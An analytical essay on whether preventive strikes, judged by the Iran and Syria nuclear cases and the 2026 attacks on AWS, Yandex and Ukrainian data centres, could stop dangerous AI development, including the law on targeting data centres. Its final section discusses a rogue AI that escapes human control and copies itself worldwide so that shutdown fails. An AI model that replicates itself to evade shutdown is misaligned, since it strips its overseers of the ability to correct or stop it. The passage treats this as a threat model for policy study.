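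Israel's raid on Syria is the best case for preventive force, but its success depended heavily on unusual circumstances. Syria relied on foreign help and had put its nuclear effort into one building. Israel said nothing in public until 2018, which allowed President Bashar al-Assad to pretend that little had happened. The Security Council did not condemn the raid, but this is weak evidence of what the law allows, because Israel had made no legal claim for other governments to accept or reject.

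### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in about a week later. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The agency considered that enough for ten bombs if enriched further, but had no proof of a systematic effort to build one. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* reports that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented no intelligence of an imminent threat.

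The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to have been operating, and Israel killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire ended the fighting after 12 days.

American officials disagreed about how much time the strikes had gained. Croucher (2026), in *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt*, lists estimates ranging from a few months, in a leaked Defense Intelligence Agency assessment, to "decades", according to President Trump. A Pentagon spokesman said one to two years. According to Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say* (2026), US intelligence agencies estimated before the strikes that Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months if it decided to. Afterwards they estimated nine months to a year. By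 those estimates, the strikes added three to nine months.

Governments also lost information. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since June 2025, and *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the uranium remains unaccounted for. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing started that day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency admits it still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

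A much larger attack on 28 February 2026 killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Israel and at targets in five Gulf states, as Just Security recounts. Iran also choked off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil. Most American strikes were on conventional forces, though Israel hit several important nuclear sites. After two months, US intelligence agencies had not changed their estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb. Eric Brewer, who used to lead American assessments of the programme, explained that as far as anyone knew, Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably in bunkers too deep to bomb.

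In July, American analysts judged that continued strikes would probably not soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). By November Trump was considering an attack on Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex to which the United States and Israel believe Iran moved thousands of centrifuges after the 2025 strikes. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank that has watched the mountain by satellite for six years, can neither confirm nor rule out the move. CSIS considers bombing Iran every few months unsustainable.

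Most of the lawyers who commented on the February attack thought it illegal. More than a hundred of them signed a letter calling it a clear violation of the Charter (Globeistan, *Over 100 international law experts warn*). The Jerusalem Institute of Justice's *The February 28 Joint Kinetic Operation and the Exercise of Preemptive Self-Defense* (2026) argues that the attack was lawful self-defence against an imminent threat. Its defenders could also point out that Iran had fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in 2024. A government that wanted to bomb a data centre because of ASI would probably have no such earlier attack to cite.

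### How far the nuclear cases apply to AI

Strikes on nuclear facilities have delayed programmes by anything from a few months to several years, but have sometimes made the targeted state more determined and led it to hide its programme better. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* reaches a similar conclusion and warns that a raid can create a false sense of security. AI differs from nuclear weapons in several ways, most of which make strikes less effective.

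Uranium enrichment leaves traces that inspectors can find with a cotton swab, and almost nobody needs uranium enriched to 60% for civilian purposes. Even so, after decades of inspections in Iran, the IAEA lost track of enough uranium for ten bombs. A forbidden AI training run leaves no traces like those from enrichment, and AI inspectors would start out knowing far less about what to look for.

Finished models are also easier to protect than uranium. Iran had to move or bury hundreds of kilograms of dangerous material. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Iran's stockpile had survived, so its timeline did not change in 2026. A developer with a copy of its model in another building would be in a similar position. A strike during training could still destroy work in progress, but developers regularly save partly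 trained models so they can resume after a breakdown.

The best argument for attacking chips is that they are harder to replace, particularly under an embargo. But no single site in a large country matters as much as Iran's main enrichment plants did. In May 2026 the world's biggest data centre held less than 4% of the AI computing capacity that companies had bought by the end of 2025.

Better algorithms would also make up for lost chips. Suppose a strike destroys all but a share *s* of a developer's chips and the developer cannot buy any more. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *k* each year, the developer recovers its earlier capacity after

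log(1/*s*) ÷ log *k* years

| Chips destroyed | Recovery if algorithms improve threefold a year | Recovery if they improve tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 months | 4 months |
| 75% | 15 months | 7 months |
| 90% | 25 months | 12 months |

Unlike enriching uranium, developing an AI system of a given ability becomes three times easier every year. A ban on research, like the one in MIRI's treaty, would lengthen these delays if governments could enforce it, while smuggled chips would shorten them. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies the assumption behind Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal, that governments can monitor AI progress and interrupt it in time to prevent a system smarter than humans. The table suggests that one interruption would seldom be enough, and Iran's experience suggests that later ones would be harder because the developer would have learned to hide its work.

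Attackers would also have less time to prepare to strike a data centre. According to Croucher, the Americans who planned the strike on Fordow, Iran's most deeply buried enrichment plant, could draw on more than 15 years of study. By contrast, the capacity of the largest AI site grew more than sevenfold in the 20 months to May 2026.

Despite these differences, a strike could succeed as Israel's did in Syria. A small country that depends on imported chips, has one large site and lacks the specialists to start again could lose its whole programme in a night, unless it had already copied a dangerous model. China has many data centres, its own chipmakers and some of the world's best researchers, so a strike on it would be more like the strikes on Iran.

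A government might still attack out of fear. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines whether AGI could lead states into war. According to a RAND analysis quoted in the newsletter Import AI, preventive attacks are most likely when a state expects a large shift in power that will leave it at a hostile rival's mercy, and believes force is a cost-effective way to stop it. AGI might well create that expectation, but on the nuclear evidence, a strike on China would not be a cost-effective way to stop the shift.

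None of the countries attacked in these cases had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, includes attacks that governments considered as well as those they carried out, and finds that actual attacks are relatively rare. In 1963 and 1964 American officials discussed striking China's nuclear facilities before it could test a bomb, but President Johnson decided against it. China carried out its first test in October 1964 and now has hundreds of nuclear warheads.

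## Attacks on data centres in the wars of 2026

Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centres in the wars of 2026. The attackers said the buildings served an enemy's armed forces, or that they were retaliating for earlier attacks. None of them was enforcing a limit on AI, and nobody had accused the owners of building ASI. The attacks are still the closest thing to a trial of what Yudkowsky and MIRI propose, and some of the targets were in Russia, a nuclear power.

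### Iran's strikes on Amazon

On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel launched their large attack on Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Both belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards.

Accounts of the third site differ. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, says that drones targeted all three sites on 1 March. The Intercept dates the strikes to three days after the war began. The most careful account, Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, by the lawyers Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, says that a drone hit something near the Bahrain site and probably damaged the site indirectly. Iran may still have been aiming at it. According to Brookings' *The national security implications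 of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), Iranian state media claimed that Iran targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

No public evidence shows whether any armed force was using the three sites. The Pentagon buys cloud services from Amazon, but its rules normally require contractors to keep its data in the United States or on its own premises. Ten days after the first strikes, Iran's Tasnim news agency listed dozens of other facilities in the region as suitable targets, including data centres owned by Microsoft and Google.

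The attacks caused structural, fire and water damage. People in the UAE lost access to banking and food-delivery apps, and the sites there were still not working normally 11 days later. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that AWS told customers in September that it could not restore data they had stored only at two of the sites. Most customers had recovered by then, using backups or copies in other regions.

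### Russia and Ukraine

In late September, Russian attacks damaged at least six Ukrainian data centres and equipment belonging to telecommunications companies. A strike on 23 September cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. Moscow claimed that the data centres were helping Ukraine's armed forces.

Ukraine retaliated against Yandex, which runs Russia's most popular search engine as well as taxi, payment and cloud services. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, describes drone attacks on three of the company's six data centres between 8 and 11 October. Two shut down completely and the third lost part of its equipment. By 23 October drones had also hit a data centre run by Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and a server farm of the social network VKontakte, according to Euronews' *Ukraine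 hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026).

Yandex reported no injuries at its three sites, but the outages extended far beyond them. ABC News' *Ukraine steps up strikes on Russia's tech infrastructure* (2026) reports that people in dozens of Russian cities, and in Kazakhstan, Belarus and Armenia, could not order taxis or use banking services. The outages also affected airport websites and glucose monitors, according to the Digital Economic Security Lab's *Data centre warfare* (2026).

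Each strike made it harder for Yandex to recover. After the first, it moved work to its other data centres, although Antoniuk's *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (2026) cites a monitoring group that recorded a fall in the network's connectivity to about 70% of normal. By 9 October, Yandex had reportedly arranged for competing cloud companies to help affected customers move, and after the third strike it advised customers not to rely only on its remaining sites. RFE/RL's *How Ukraine's Strikes On Data Centers Disrupted Taxis, Shopping, And Business* reports that repairs will take months, and experts told Euronews that repairs could take years.

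The damage to Russian AI is less certain than the Euronews headline suggests. Yandex trains its models on three supercomputers, which are all reportedly at the two sites that shut down, but it has not disclosed whether they were harmed. The Council on Foreign Relations expects a setback because the machines use American chips that Russia cannot easily replace. It expects almost no effect on the global AI race, since by one Russian estimate the country was already three to five years behind.

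### Reach, recovery and retaliation

In under eight months, three countries hit or damaged at least 14 data centres, which supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that such buildings are easy to disrupt. But these were well-known commercial sites, so the attackers did not have to find a hidden cluster or work out whether a forbidden training run was under way. The sites were also small by the standards of frontier AI. The three Yandex centres had a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts, roughly a ninth of what the computing hardware at New Carlisle can draw.

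Russia did not answer the strikes on Yandex with nuclear weapons, but that gives supporters of enforcement little reason to expect the same restraint after an attack in peacetime. Russia and Ukraine had already been fighting a full-scale war for more than four and a half years, and Russia was not relying on Yandex to make it the dominant power. An American strike on a leading Chinese laboratory would start a war and destroy something that China might value far more than Russia valued Yandex.

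The civilian harm came mostly from the loss of services. Building data centres in remote places, as the MAIM proposal advises, would protect neighbours from an explosion but not a patient whose glucose monitor depends on the servers inside. Keeping AI training in separate buildings from everyday services would help more. Yandex ran both at two of the sites that Ukraine hit.

Most AWS customers restored their services by moving them elsewhere, while the damaged buildings stayed out of use for far longer. An enforcer might welcome this, because a strike could interrupt training for months while customers switched to another supplier. But they can switch only if another supplier has room. Ukraine moved its critical government and banking systems abroad in 2022. Russia concentrated its systems at home because of Western sanctions and its own policy of digital independence, and the Digital Economic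 Security Lab considers it the more exposed of the two. MIRI's treaty would deny chips to countries that stay outside it, so their civilians would probably have as few alternatives as the Russians had.

President Zelensky explained the strikes on Yandex by saying, "We always respond in kind." In October Iran's security chief threatened to attack data centres and undersea cables in the Gulf if the fighting there resumed. A government that bombed a data centre to prevent ASI could expect retaliation against its own data centres.

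The attacks have also led governments to rethink how they protect data centres. Russia's digital ministry is working with its defence ministry on protection for Yandex. The UAE is reportedly reviewing its plans for Stargate UAE, an AI campus that was originally meant to cover ten square miles and that Iran has threatened by name. Brookings warns that reinforced buildings and air defences are expensive and may not work reliably against sustained attacks. Spreading the equipment out may therefore look like the better investment, and *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) recommends it.

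The advice to disperse computing across small sites is sensible for keeping banks and hospitals running, but following it would make an AI treaty harder to verify, because small sites are harder to find. Governments now have reason to disperse their computing even if nobody ever threatens to enforce AI rules by force.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict applies once one state attacks another, and it governs how both sides fight regardless of who started the war or whether they had the right to. Iran's bombardment created an armed conflict with the UAE and Bahrain, and a single airstrike on an unlicensed data centre in another country would also create one. The attacker would then need a lawful target as well as a lawful reason to use force.

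A building is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Klonowska and Schmitt explain that whether a data centre qualifies depends on how the armed forces are using that building now or will almost certainly use it later. A contract between its owner and the military is not enough, nor is the fact that a military AI system was once trained there. The prevailing view is that an attacker who is in doubt must treat the building as civilian.

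This is a serious obstacle to a strike meant to prevent extinction. A company that might build a misaligned ASI by accident is not contributing to military action, however dangerous its work is. Evidence of a training run above a treaty's limit would not prove military use either. The case would be stronger against a government building an ASI to defeat other countries' armed forces, or against a site currently running or retraining a model for use in combat. The legal scholar Ioannis Kalpouzos told The Intercept that such retraining could make a site targetable.

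In Just Security's translation, Iranian state television said that Iran attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in enemy operations, but an attacker has to establish that role before attacking. The Intercept understood the broadcast to mean that Iran wanted to highlight the role, which would be less absurd but would still require evidence. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls the attacks likely war crimes. Klonowska and Schmitt say more cautiously that the strikes were unlawful if no armed force was using the sites or was about to use them. Their position is sounder while outsiders don't know what the servers were doing.

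Russia and Ukraine both belong to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Retaliation therefore does not make a target lawful, and Ukraine needs a military reason for each strike on Yandex, as Russia does for each strike on a Ukrainian data centre. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines the justifications the two governments have offered.

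### Buildings that soldiers and civilians share

Many data centres serve armed forces and civilians at once. Under the dominant legal view, military use turns the whole building into a military objective. The attacker must still obey the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian property is excessive compared with the military advantage.

Lawyers disagree about whether civilian servers count as civilian property when they share a data centre with military ones. The United States and Israel do not count them separately. The International Committee of the Red Cross does, and would also expect the attacker to use a narrower method if feasible, such as a cyber operation against only the military servers. Under both views, the attacker must consider foreseeable injury and death outside the building. The failure of medical devices could therefore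 weigh against a strike, but inconvenience such as trouble ordering a taxi would not. Outsiders seldom know which services a data centre supports, so an attacker may not foresee the worst effects.

UNIDIR says that a data centre can be a military objective even if copies of its contents exist elsewhere. Klonowska and Schmitt agree, but add that destroying one site then brings a smaller military advantage, which justifies less harm to civilians. By the same reasoning, the more copies of an AI model a developer has made, the less a strike on one building would achieve and the harder the strike would be to defend in law.

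Defenders must also take all feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control from the effects of attacks. A government could keep military work out of commercial data centres, as South Korea does by storing sensitive defence documents in its own centre. If it needs a commercial supplier, it could ask for a separate building. If that is impractical, it could at least avoid sites that hold health or banking data. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) argues that putting military data and models in a shared commercial cloud makes civilian infrastructure a more plausible target and the harm harder to contain.

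These choices are easiest to make before construction. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) stresses that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the danger to civilians in war. UNIDIR wants governments and technology companies to settle which of them is responsible for what. It also warns that the computers an army depends on may be in a neutral country, which could tempt the army's enemy to widen the war. Similarly, a state trying to stop an American company's training run might have to bomb a data centre in the UAE.

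### What a strike cannot destroy

Only AWS customers who had copied their data outside the damaged buildings could recover. Copies would protect an AI model in the same way.

Suppose that there are *n* copies of a model, and that an attacker has an independent probability *d* of finding and destroying each one. The chance that at least one survives is

1 − *d*ⁿ

If there are 20 copies of a model and attackers have a 95% chance of destroying each one, the chance that at least one survives is about 64%. Even at 99%, it is about 18%. Destroying chips would still limit how many copies could run and how fast they could do research. A strike might therefore slow a dangerous project after its model had spread, but it could not restore the situation before the model existed.

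The problem is worse if the AI makes the copies itself. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a preliminary study for RAND, imagines an AI that has escaped human control, spread around the world and become an imminent threat to humanity. He left out airstrikes on computing and power facilities because they would be hard to carry out on a global scale. He examined three other emergency measures, and found none that was likely to be reliable:

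- Nuclear explosions in space, meant to disable electronics, would have very uncertain effects on the AI. They could cripple the infrastructure that people need to survive, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for a first strike.
- A global internet shutdown would severely disrupt society and would probably be incomplete.
- Specialised AI tools sent to fight the rogue system would do less damage, but nobody knows whether they would work or stay under control themselves.

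Vermeer concludes that governments should plan together before a crisis and, above all, prevent one. His study covers only the most extreme cases and sets aside local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, so it does not show that a prompt shutdown would fail. OpenAI turned off the model behind most of the agents in the July incident. Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes cases in which people could regain control by making extreme sacrifices from those in which they never could. Bombing a data centre might help in the first kind, if the AI had not spread far.

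Governments would also have to know what they were fighting. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants, playing the president's most senior security advisers, responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their most important needs was to establish who or what was responsible. A government that blamed a rival by mistake might bomb the rival's data centres and start a war while the AI kept running elsewhere.
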